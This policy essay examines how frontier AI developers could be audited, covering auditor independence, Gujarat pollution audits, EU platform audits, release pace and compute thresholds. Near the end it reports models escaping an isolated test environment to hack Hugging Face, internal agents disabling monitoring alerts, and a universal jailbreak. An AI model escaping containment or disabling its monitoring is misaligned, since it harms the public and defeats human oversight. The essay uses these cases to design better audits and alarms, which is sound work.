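Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the FDA's review deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. In the figures they first published, drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

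FDA staff disputed the study in a letter to the same journal and pointed to errors in its data. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the data but stood by their conclusion. The first estimates were also very uncertain because safety withdrawals are rare. The 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could have been small or very large. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and a different group of co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

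One explanation is that reviewers rush to meet the deadline. Another is that difficult drugs take up the whole review period and may be more dangerous however long the FDA spends on them. Comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved after it helps to separate the two explanations, since both groups had long reviews, but reviewers don't choose at random which drugs to delay. There is stronger evidence that approvals cluster before the deadline than that the deadline leads to less safe drugs.

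AI reviewers could feel the same pressure more strongly, since 30 days is a small fraction of the time the FDA gets and the developer may be losing customers to rivals every week. The law should let a reviewer answer "not enough evidence" at the deadline without treating this as a failure to decide. The agency could also publish how many decisions it makes in the last few days before a deadline, and whether the models it decides on in those days later have more safety incidents than others. With 40 models a year, though, the agency would need several years to detect even a fairly large difference.

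## Can auditors be independent when there are only a few companies to audit?

Five companies will very probably need an auditor when the Illinois duty begins: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia earn far more than the revenue threshold, and each would join them if one of its own models passed the computing threshold. Large Chinese developers that do business in Illinois might qualify too. Nobody has published an official list yet. ARI expects its federal scheme to cover "a handful" of developers at first and more later.

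Suppose an audit firm has five clients that each pay it $2 million a year, and it spends $9 million a year on staff and offices, leaving a profit of $1 million. If one client leaves, revenue falls by 20 percent to $8 million, and the firm loses $1 million a year unless it lays people off. To make up the lost revenue, it would have to charge the other four clients 25 percent more. A firm with the same costs and revenue but 100 equal clients would lose only 1 percent of its revenue if one left, and its profit would fall to $900,000.

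The firm with 100 clients could also look for another client to replace one that left, but the firm with five already audits the whole market. If two firms shared the five developers, the smaller one would have two clients and would lose half its revenue if either left.

Auditors are scarce, which gives them some protection from dismissal because a developer may struggle to find a replacement. But Illinois does not license auditors, so a developer that disagrees with a demanding specialist can replace it with an accounting firm that asks fewer technical questions.

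An auditor can depend on developers without taking their money. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the labs will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. METR does not accept funding from AI companies, but it needs their models, records and staff for most of its work. Changing who pays the auditor would not relieve that pressure, but a legal right of access would relieve some of it, at least for the work the right covers.

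### Other effects of small numbers

An auditor with many similar clients can spot an unusual one. If 95 of 100 companies document every failed safety test and five document none, the auditor knows to ask those five why. With only five developers to audit, one unusual company shifts the average a lot, and a bad habit that all five share looks like normal practice. An auditor with a single client can compare it only with what the other developers choose to publish.

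Having only a few companies also makes it hard to publish totals without revealing individual companies' secrets. ARI would have developers file confidential reports on how much computing power they devote to autonomous AI research, and the government would publish aggregate figures. Suppose the published average for five developers is 30 percent. A developer whose own figure is 20 percent can work out that the other four average 32.5 percent. If three of those four have announced their figures, it can also calculate the last one. The government could publish a wide range instead, or wait a year, but the public would learn less. The problem matters less for safety failures, because a regulator may have good reason to name the companies involved anyway.

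Frontier developers would like to hire the people who can audit them. An auditor who hopes for a job at a client may go easy on it, and one who has just left a developer may end up reviewing a former colleague's decisions. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions. But a rule that barred auditors from joining any covered developer for two years after leaving the audit firm would close off most of the best-paid jobs in the field, and fewer researchers would become auditors. A narrower rule could bar people only from joining a company they had recently audited and from auditing a recent employer.

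Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a firm can't audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. A listed company that loses its auditor this way can hire another. But if an AI law copied the rule, a developer could get rid of its most demanding auditor by offering the lead examiner a senior job. The law should therefore delay the examiner's start date at the developer and let the audit firm stay on.

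Companies also have more influence over the rules when there are few of them. In a sector with thousands of firms, a regulator hears many conflicting views and can often find someone with no stake in a given clause. In frontier AI, almost everyone with direct experience of running a safety programme works for, or has recently left, a company the clause would bind. Each company can also predict how a wording would affect it and lobby accordingly. ARI would let developers contribute to standards but leave the decisions to the regulator. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of everyone.

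That proposal benefits from the small number of companies, since one good example among five is hard to dismiss as an anomaly. It also changes what developers will want to reveal. A company that is ahead on safety may welcome a rule that makes its rivals spend money to catch up, but one that has tried an expensive safeguard and doesn't want to keep it has a reason not to mention it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

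The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution on three visits and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The rules already limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant. The regulator could also strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

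Few people involved trusted the results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 into a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

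- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

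Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulates (a common air pollutant), mostly by a narrow margin, but the backchecks found 59 percent over the limit.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

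The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system made the estimated fall larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations but remained statistically significant.

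Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now matches auditors with plants, so neither auditors nor officials can choose the matches, and each plant pays a fixed price.

### What carries over to AI

The old system in Gujarat had the same basic flaw as the Illinois audit, because the company chose and paid its examiner. Auditors made up numbers despite rotation, a cap on workload and a threat of disqualification, so a legislature should not expect those safeguards to be enough by themselves. The low price was a warning sign, and an AI regulator could look for the same sign by collecting data on fees and hours. It could then ask how a firm had completed a $1 million audit for $300,000.

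The experiment cannot show which change had the most effect, because the researchers introduced most of them as a package. They had too few plants to test each one separately. They have weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because reported pollution jumped at the treated plants just when that pay began. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if auditors were paid from a central pool but not assigned to plants, a plant could still shop for a friendly auditor.

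Backchecks are harder to copy in AI audits. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the two readings. A second AI examiner can rerun a capability test on the same version of a model, but may reasonably disagree with the first about whether a late review was a "material" deviation. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore suit the repeatable parts of an audit, such as test results and checks that a document existed on a given date. If the regulator also paid auditors for agreeing with a second examiner on judgments, auditors would learn to guess what that examiner would say.

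The two settings differ even more in scale. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, enough to assign them at random and rank them by accuracy. With five developers, backchecking 20 percent of audits would mean repeating one audit a year. It would be better to repeat 20 percent of the work within every audit. If an auditor sampled 40 release decisions at each developer, a second team could recheck eight of them, so every auditor would expect some of its work to be rechecked.

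The plants also had good reason to care about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them in the year before the study. Illinois can seek a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation, so honest audits may change developers' behavior less there. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

### Europe's audits of very large platforms

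The European Union already requires a small group of powerful technology companies to be audited every year. Under Article 37 of its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must hire an independent auditor to check their compliance with the Act, including how they handle complaints about illegal content and assess "systemic risks" to the public. This duty depends on the size of a service's audience and is separate from the AI Act, but some frontier developers are subject to both. The audits have covered services owned by Google and Meta since the first round, and in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

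Nineteen services published their first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act in late 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of them, while FTI Consulting audited X and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reports that many of the auditors had existing relationships with the platforms. EY, for instance, audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube under the Act and had long audited the financial accounts of their parent companies. According to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*, the rules leave it to the platform to verify its auditor's capabilities and independence.

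*From regulation to reality*, by KPMG staff in Compact, counts adverse or qualified overall opinions for 18 of the 19 services. The findings on individual obligations were much milder, but a single failed obligation can make the overall opinion adverse or qualified.

| Findings on single obligations | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
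| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These figures come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which attributes the change to better compliance. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in that explanation. The second round also included four new services, and X had changed its auditor.

In the first round of DSA audits, FTI was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions about how a platform managed systemic risk. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected those risks. X declined to follow the firm's recommendations and then replaced FTI with an accounting firm, BDO. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that BDO gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was investigating. KPMG found that X's second audit contained no negative opinion on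 any single obligation. On December 5, 2025, shortly after X published that audit, the Commission fined the company €120 million for breaching transparency obligations.

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group advises auditors to avoid judging many of the matters the Commission is already investigating, since it may have evidence they haven't seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no basis for this advice in the Act. He points out that EY skipped 14 provisions at Facebook for this reason, even though Facebook had cooperated fully. Because so few firms do the audits, their shared reading of the law became normal practice.

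Holznagel also objects that auditors let the platforms define the standards. EY agreed with Meta not to interpret the law, and where the Act requires a "timely" decision on a complaint, EY used Meta's own definition of 72 hours. He found little sign of extensive hands-on testing. The auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a process for assessing risk and did not ask whether its conclusions were right. EY, KPMG and Deloitte expressly declined to give an opinion on how the platforms' algorithms were designed or operated. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all nineteen reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data.

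The third round came out around December 1, 2026, and auditors again declined to assess some risks. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Deloitte excluded seven potential risks at the clothing marketplace Shein because of open investigations. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. It also criticised AliExpress, whose first auditor was KPMG. So a company that changes its auditor does not always get a more lenient one, and a critical firm can lose a client and stay in business. But FTI is a large consulting firm with many other sources of income, which a small AI evaluator would not have.

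An AI audit law could easily avoid some of these problems. It could bar auditors from withholding an opinion because an investigation is still open. It could also require a developer that changes auditors to disclose whether it dismissed the old one and whether the two had recently disagreed, as American listed companies must. Europe may revise its own rules, since the Commission opened an evaluation of the Act on December 4. The topics listed in The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) do not include the audits.

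### A fund for audit fees

ARI proposes that developers pay their audit fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would then pay the auditors. This would stop developers from delaying payment over an unwelcome finding or bargaining for a cheaper, less thorough audit. However, if developers still chose their auditors, the fund would pay whichever auditor they chose, and auditors would still want to be chosen again.

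Someone also has to set the price of each audit. Gujarat could use a flat rate because its plants were fairly similar, but auditing Google will take more work than auditing a laboratory with one product. The regulator could approve a number of hours for each developer and raise the money through a levy on AI spending. California's expert panel has suggested a surcharge on audit fees to help pay for the CalCompute public computing cluster, but a surcharge, unlike a levy on AI spending, would make each extra hour of auditing more expensive.

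A fund makes the auditor dependent on the regulator instead. An administration in conflict with one developer could pay for an unusually long audit of that company, or cut the fund's money if it opposed all audits. Fixed rates and a protected source of income would limit both risks, though Congress could still change them.

### Why a revenue cap may be unworkable

ARI would also limit the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from any one developer. European law has a milder rule for financial auditors. Once a listed client has supplied more than 15 percent of an auditor's total fees for three years in a row, the auditor must discuss safeguards with the client's audit committee. A specialist AI auditor with no other income would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15 percent.

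The table assumes that five developers pay equal fees and that auditors have no other income. In the last column, two different firms audit each developer.

| Most that one client may supply | Clients each auditor needs | Auditors the market can support | Auditors, if each developer has two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7 | None | None |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| One third | 3 | 1 | 3 |
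| 50% | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A strict cap would therefore create a monopoly. To support three auditors with one audit per developer, the law would have to let one of them earn all its revenue from one client. Unequal fees make the problem worse. If Google's audit cost twice as much as each of the others, even a firm that audited all five developers would get a third of its revenue from Google. Dividing the work by type of risk doesn't help, because a firm that tests only cyber capabilities still has at most five clients.

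ARI wants the cap to be "calibrated for the market's size". In a market this small, that could mean a cap of 50 percent or more, which would do little to keep auditors independent.

Auditors could meet a strict cap on the share of their income that comes from one developer by earning money elsewhere. A Big Four firm would pass easily, since a $2 million audit is a tiny part of its revenue. But it may also sell tax advice or consulting to the same developer, so the cap should count everything the client buys. Even then, the partner in charge may depend on that client for promotion. Nonprofits could count grants as other income, provided that the donors don't have large investments in the developers. Such a cap would mostly favor big firms, which lack the rarest technical skills.

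### Rotation with two or three auditors

Rotation limits how long an auditor can keep a client. An auditor who will have to leave has less to gain from pleasing the company, and the next firm may find what the last one missed. Both effects weaken when there are few audit firms. With ten firms taking three-year turns, a firm that leaves a client would wait 27 years to return. With two, it would be back in three years and would still have reason to stay on good terms with the client. The two firms would also take turns reviewing each other's work, which might make each reluctant to criticize the other.

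Conflicts of interest can further reduce the choice of auditors. If there are three qualified firms, but one has just finished its term and another advises the developer on security, the developer can only hire the third. Each new team also has to learn the developer's internal systems. If that takes six months, it uses up a sixth of a three-year term.

Rotation can also conflict with a revenue cap. Under a 20 percent cap, a specialist firm has to audit all five developers to stay within it. Its successor would have no AI clients until the changeover but would need a full team ready on the first day.

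In a small market, individual auditors could rotate instead of firms. American law already requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years. This prevents one person from spending ten years with the same client, though it doesn't reduce the firm's need for revenue. ARI would also rotate government examiners, since they too can grow close to the companies they visit.

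### Assignment by government

Assigning auditors to developers is the most direct way to address developers' power to choose their own, and California's panel has asked the state to consider it. Under ARI's plan, the government would eventually assign one of each developer's two private auditors. An assigned auditor has no reason to build a reputation for leniency, since developers don't award the work.

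With only two or three qualified audit firms, a lottery to assign auditors would add little, and its result would be easy to guess. But Duflo and colleagues stress that assignment also prevents a company from dismissing its auditor to get a better report. It has this benefit even if only one firm is available. The regulator could appoint that firm for three years at a fixed fee and remove it only for misconduct or poor work. The auditor could then report a serious failure without risking its next payment.

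Assigned auditors may still want favors from developers. A research group might hope for early access to the next model for a separate study, and an accounting firm might want to sell the company other services. The law could ban auditors from doing other paid work for the developer during their term and for a year afterwards, and require them to disclose any access the developer gives them voluntarily.

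Officials could also assign auditors badly, out of favoritism or ignorance. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. In a market with two auditors, withdrawing one firm's accreditation would leave the other with every client. Financial regulators have faced a similar problem since 2002, when the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, left four large accounting firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies. The overseer would need smaller penalties it could actually use, such as removing the lead auditor or having another team repeat part of the work at the firm's expense.

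## Can audits keep pace with companies that release new models every few weeks?

A yearly audit can keep up with how a company makes safety decisions, but not with its models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 tests into one index of AI capability. The top-scoring model on that index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and new leaders kept the top score for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, about seven models would take the lead between one yearly audit and the next.

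The count makes the race look more dramatic than it was, because Epoch treats any higher score as a new lead, however small, and the new leader often comes from the same company. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro overtook the company's own GPT-5 by half a point, well within the margin of error. But an auditor still has new work to do when the same client releases another model.

Epoch had not published a newer count by late November, but the lead has kept changing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GPT-6 Astra first on September 16 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. The leader in June had 161, so the lead probably changed two or three times over the summer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a change to the index's method on November 4, so later leaders can't simply be added to the 17.

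Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a different index. On November 18 it gave Claude Fable 5.2 65 points, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), a Japanese news report. All three models were then less than ten days old, based on the release dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

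### One company's launches in a year

OpenAI launched models at least nine times between February 5 and November 17, 2026, or about once every five weeks. Suppose an auditor had examined the company's records for the year ending June 30.

| Launch in 2026 | Models | Inside the audit? |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Yes |
| March 5 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | Yes |
| March 17 | GPT-5.4 mini and nano | Yes |
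| April 23 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | Yes |
| June 26 (preview), July 9 (general release) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Preview only |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | No |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| By November 13 | GPT-6 Cyber | No |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No |

The release of GPT-5.6 straddled the end of the audit period. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview four days before the period ended, and LLM Reference's *GPT-5.6 Models by OpenAI* dates the general release to July 9. The auditor would therefore see the decision to let in a few customers but not the riskier decision to let in everyone. OpenAI's release notes date GPT-6.1 Sol to September 29, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the launch of its two successors to exactly seven weeks later. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol would both have to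 wait for the following year's audit.

An audit of the whole calendar year would cover all nine launches, but its findings would come late. If the auditor reported at the end of March 2027, GPT-5.3 Codex would have been on the market for almost 14 months, and OpenAI, at its usual pace, would have launched two or three more times since the audit period ended.

Other developers release models at a similar pace. Anthropic launched five between February 5 and June 9, according to Epoch's data. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched flagship models within ten days, so an auditor with two of them as clients would have had to follow both launches at once.

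The number of models can also be a misleading guide to how much an auditor must examine. TecAdmin describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, available only to organizations that Anthropic has verified. An auditor would need to examine the underlying model's capabilities only once, but each product's safeguards separately. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, so an auditor would also want to check how OpenAI approves them.

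Outsiders can still catch some lapses quickly. On July 10, the newsletter Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported that SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) might have broken California's SB 53 with a model it had released within the previous 72 hours. A yearly audit might not have covered that release until months later. This is a good reason to keep requiring transparency reports on the day of release, since journalists and officials can check them without waiting for an audit.

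### Danger before release

A model can do damage before any customer uses it. ARI says there is already evidence that models can cross dangerous capability thresholds inside a company before the public has access to them, so its blueprint counts internal use as deployment. An audit timed to launches would start too late for these models and would miss any that the company never launched.

The best-known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing two models in an environment that should have been isolated. The models escaped, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. One of the two was an internal model that OpenAI had not released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #179 Part 1* that OpenAI had lowered the cyber safeguards for the test and left the internal model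 unsupervised for a week, although earlier models had also escaped from test environments. OpenAI later deactivated the internal model permanently.

OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over it on November 16, alleging that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier warning signs and that this was one of 80 known incidents. No court has yet tested those claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

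No law required an outside examination of OpenAI at the time. If one had, the result would have depended heavily on the kind of examination.

A yearly compliance audit could have helped only if it had taken place before July. If OpenAI had kept records of the earlier escapes, an auditor who finished in April could have asked what the company had changed after each one and who watched its tests. Those questions might have given OpenAI three months' warning. But if the safety framework did not cover supervising tests, a compliance auditor might have had no breach to report. An audit after July would have examined a failure that everyone already knew about, though it could still have checked whether the repairs worked.

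A pre-release review would probably have missed the danger in July, which came from OpenAI's own use of two models with weaker safeguards. One model was still only in internal use, so no launch would have triggered a review. A review of the other might have found that it was good at breaking into computers, but OpenAI presumably suspected this already, since it was running a hacking test. Reviewers also concentrate on the version that customers will get, with its safeguards on.

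Reviewers struggle to keep up even with the public version. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the UK AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round the model's safeguards, in six hours of expert testing. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the new safeguards worked.

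An embedded evaluator would have had the best chance of preventing the July attack. Before the test, the evaluator could have asked who would monitor it and how OpenAI had fixed the earlier escapes. During the unsupervised week, an evaluator with access to the network logs might have noticed traffic leaving an environment that should have had no outgoing traffic. But OpenAI's own staff could presumably have read those logs too, so access alone would not have been enough. The evaluator's agreement would also have had to cover the test, because an evaluator hired to study a few claims about one model might have had no reason to look at how the company was testing another.

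An automatic alarm would have been faster than any of these examiners. It could stop a test as soon as a supposedly isolated machine contacted the internet. The auditor would need to check that the alarm worked and that the models could not turn it off. In early October, OpenAI reported finding that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Bonta's lawsuit, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The alarm should therefore run on a separate system that the agents cannot reach.

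### Compute thresholds lose their meaning

Epoch's estimates suggest that developers can already build highly capable models with far less than the 10^26 operations that most of these laws use as a threshold.

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
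| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

Only Grok 4 clearly passes the threshold. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, the most capable model in the world for two months of 2025 was not a "frontier model" under the Illinois definition. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any other model above the threshold, but a newer company whose efficient models all fell below it would not be.

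DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about the same as GPT-5 with roughly a seventh of the computation, and slightly above Grok 4 with about a fiftieth. The scores are close enough that their order could be wrong, and Epoch calls two of the compute estimates speculative. But DeepSeek's model would need more than ten times as much computation to reach 10^26 operations, so a modest error would not change the conclusion. Its estimated computation is also just below the 10^25 operations above which the European Union's AI Act, as passed, presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

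Some of the saving may come from copying. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that senior US officials accuse Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training on their outputs. If they are right, the cheap model depends on an expensive one that another company built. Even then, a regulator still has to deal with a capable model whose developer falls below the threshold.

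A scheduled review would help if it came often enough and could lower the threshold. The FRONTIER Act requires a review only every two years and allows only increases. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise by about 28 points between reviews, roughly the gap between o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and GPT-6 Astra.

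ARI's fixed cycle of reviews would allow reductions too, and a yearly cycle would be reasonable. But lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would still leave out DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a much lower figure would bring in many weak models. The spending test would exclude most small developers, but also a small company that had trained a powerful model cheaply.

The performance-based definition that Brundage and colleagues prefer would do better here. DeepSeek-V4-Pro outscored OpenAI's o3, the leader a year earlier, so it was less than a year behind the frontier. But a law based on performance needs a stable way to measure it, and Epoch has already changed the method behind its index. The regulator could keep the compute threshold for routine cases and also have the power to designate a model that matches recent leaders on several published tests. The developer would need a chance to contest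 the designation, because companies can train models to do well on particular tests.

### Frameworks that change between audits

A developer can also change the rules it will be audited against. In Illinois, it must publish and justify a material change to its framework, but it does not need anyone's approval. Suppose a framework requires two weeks of outside testing before each launch, and in May the company reduces this to three days. If it launches a model in June after four days of testing, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance in December, even though four days would have violated the framework in April.

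The auditor should compare each launch with the version of the framework in force on the day, and list every promise the company has weakened since the last audit. This would take little extra work and would not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate. It would also show if a company had relaxed a rule shortly before a launch that would have broken it.

ARI would go further by setting minimum federal standards whose safety margins could never fall from one cycle to the next. Regulators could relax a technical requirement if safety research had made it unnecessary, as long as the public remained equally safe. A company whose framework promised more than the minimum could apparently still weaken its commitments to that level. Raising the minimum to match the best current practice would leave less room to do so.

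### Examining the company and what changes in it

When a company launches models often, auditors can learn more by auditing the whole company, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, than by auditing one model at a time. If it launches nine times a year, an auditor can compare nine release decisions. The auditor might find that the safety team had three weeks for testing in February but four days in November, a problem that no test of the November model would reveal.

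An auditor who examines a company's processes still has to choose the right ones. In July the failure was in how OpenAI ran a test, so an auditor who had looked only at release decisions would have missed it. A careful process can also produce a wrong answer about an unfamiliar model. Auditing processes reduces the need to examine every model, but someone still has to test the most capable ones.

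Findings from yearly audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as expired when an assumption fails. For example, an auditor might conclude that a developer can safely test a model's hacking skills as long as the test machines have no internet connection and someone monitors every run. If the developer then connected the machines to the internet, the finding would expire immediately and the auditor would have to look again.

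This is a better trigger for re-examination than a new model. Examining each of OpenAI's nine launches for three weeks would have taken 27 weeks of the year, though many of them may have changed nothing that an earlier finding depended on. A company could also make an important change without launching anything, for instance by giving its internal agents permission to edit their own monitoring software.

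The law would need to define a material change, since a developer that decides for itself will be tempted to call most changes minor. It could list changes that always count, such as switching off a safeguard for an internal test, giving agents access to new systems, or shortening a required test. It should also measure change from the last examination. Otherwise a company could make ten small changes, none large enough to trigger a review. ARI would add "for-cause" examinations, which an incident report or a whistleblower could trigger. Those would catch some changes the company failed to declare.

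### Quarterly and four-day filings

ARI proposes that developers report confidentially to the government on automated AI research, following a timetable that American securities law sets for listed companies. A developer would file every quarter and, if the automation of its research changed materially in between, report the change within four business days of discovering it. It would also have to report any responses that its safety framework required.

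The reports would rely on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of results that a person examined. They would also have to show whether human review was meaningful. A supervisor who approves 2,000 changes a day is probably not reading them. ARI's test is whether the volume and speed of the work leave enough time for a real assessment, and whether people can step in before the company uses the results.

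A quarter is about 13 weeks, nearly twice the median time that a model stays in the lead. If a company doubled its use of autonomous research in the first week of a quarter, officials relying on the quarterly report would learn of it more than three months later. The four-day filing is therefore the more important half of the proposal, but it depends on a clear definition of "material". The regulator could set a number, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of computing power since the last filing, so that a company couldn't describe a rapid increase as ordinary growth.

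These filings would probably not have revealed the July incident, because they cover research automation and OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills. ARI separately calls for companies to report safety incidents promptly, but a company can report only what it has noticed. The four-day period starts at discovery, so poor monitoring gives a company more time. A law could reduce that advantage by requiring the company to run specified checks every week and treating it as aware of the results.

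The filings also come from the developer, so someone else has to verify them. Securities law again offers a model, since outside accountants do a limited review of a listed company's quarterly accounts and audit its annual accounts. An AI auditor could quickly check each quarterly filing and compare all four with the underlying records once a year. Legislators could later extend the forms to cover other subjects, such as lowered safeguards and escapes from test environments.

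### Continuous monitoring and its costs

Brundage and colleagues would divide the auditing work by how quickly things change. People would examine what changes slowly, such as management and safety culture, in periodic deep reviews. Software would monitor the parts of a system that can change overnight. It might send the same few hundred dangerous requests to a model every day and alert the auditor if the model starts answering them. It could also check whether the model in use matches the one the company approved.

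An auditor can monitor a product fairly easily by connecting to it as a customer would. Internal models, which release-based reviews miss, are harder to monitor because the company controls the systems and the logs. Continuous monitoring also produces false alarms. If the software sends 50 alerts a week and 49 are harmless, the auditor may stop reading them carefully, so a scheme should measure how quickly someone investigates each alert as well as how many the software sends.

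Developers can reasonably object that continuous auditing takes up engineers' time and exposes secrets to more people for longer. If six evaluators working inside a company each need three hours of its staff's time a week, the total is 18 hours, less than half of one full-time job, which a frontier developer can easily spare. But the evaluators' questions will go mainly to the few people who understand the safeguards, and probably in the week before a launch, when those people are busiest. Answering them might leave less time for the safety work that the evaluators came to examine.

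Much of this burden is avoidable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate procedures wherever they can. An auditor who can search existing records also does not need an engineer to prepare a report. The law could let a developer postpone interviews for a few days around a launch, as long as the auditor kept access to the logs. Most detailed questions about management can wait for the yearly audit.

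Giving auditors a permanent connection to a company's systems makes secrets harder to protect because it gives thieves another way in. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and with the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. They suggest using restricted teams on the company's premises and having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The summary could be wrong, though, and if the developer's own model wrote it, the auditor would be relying on a system it was supposed to check.

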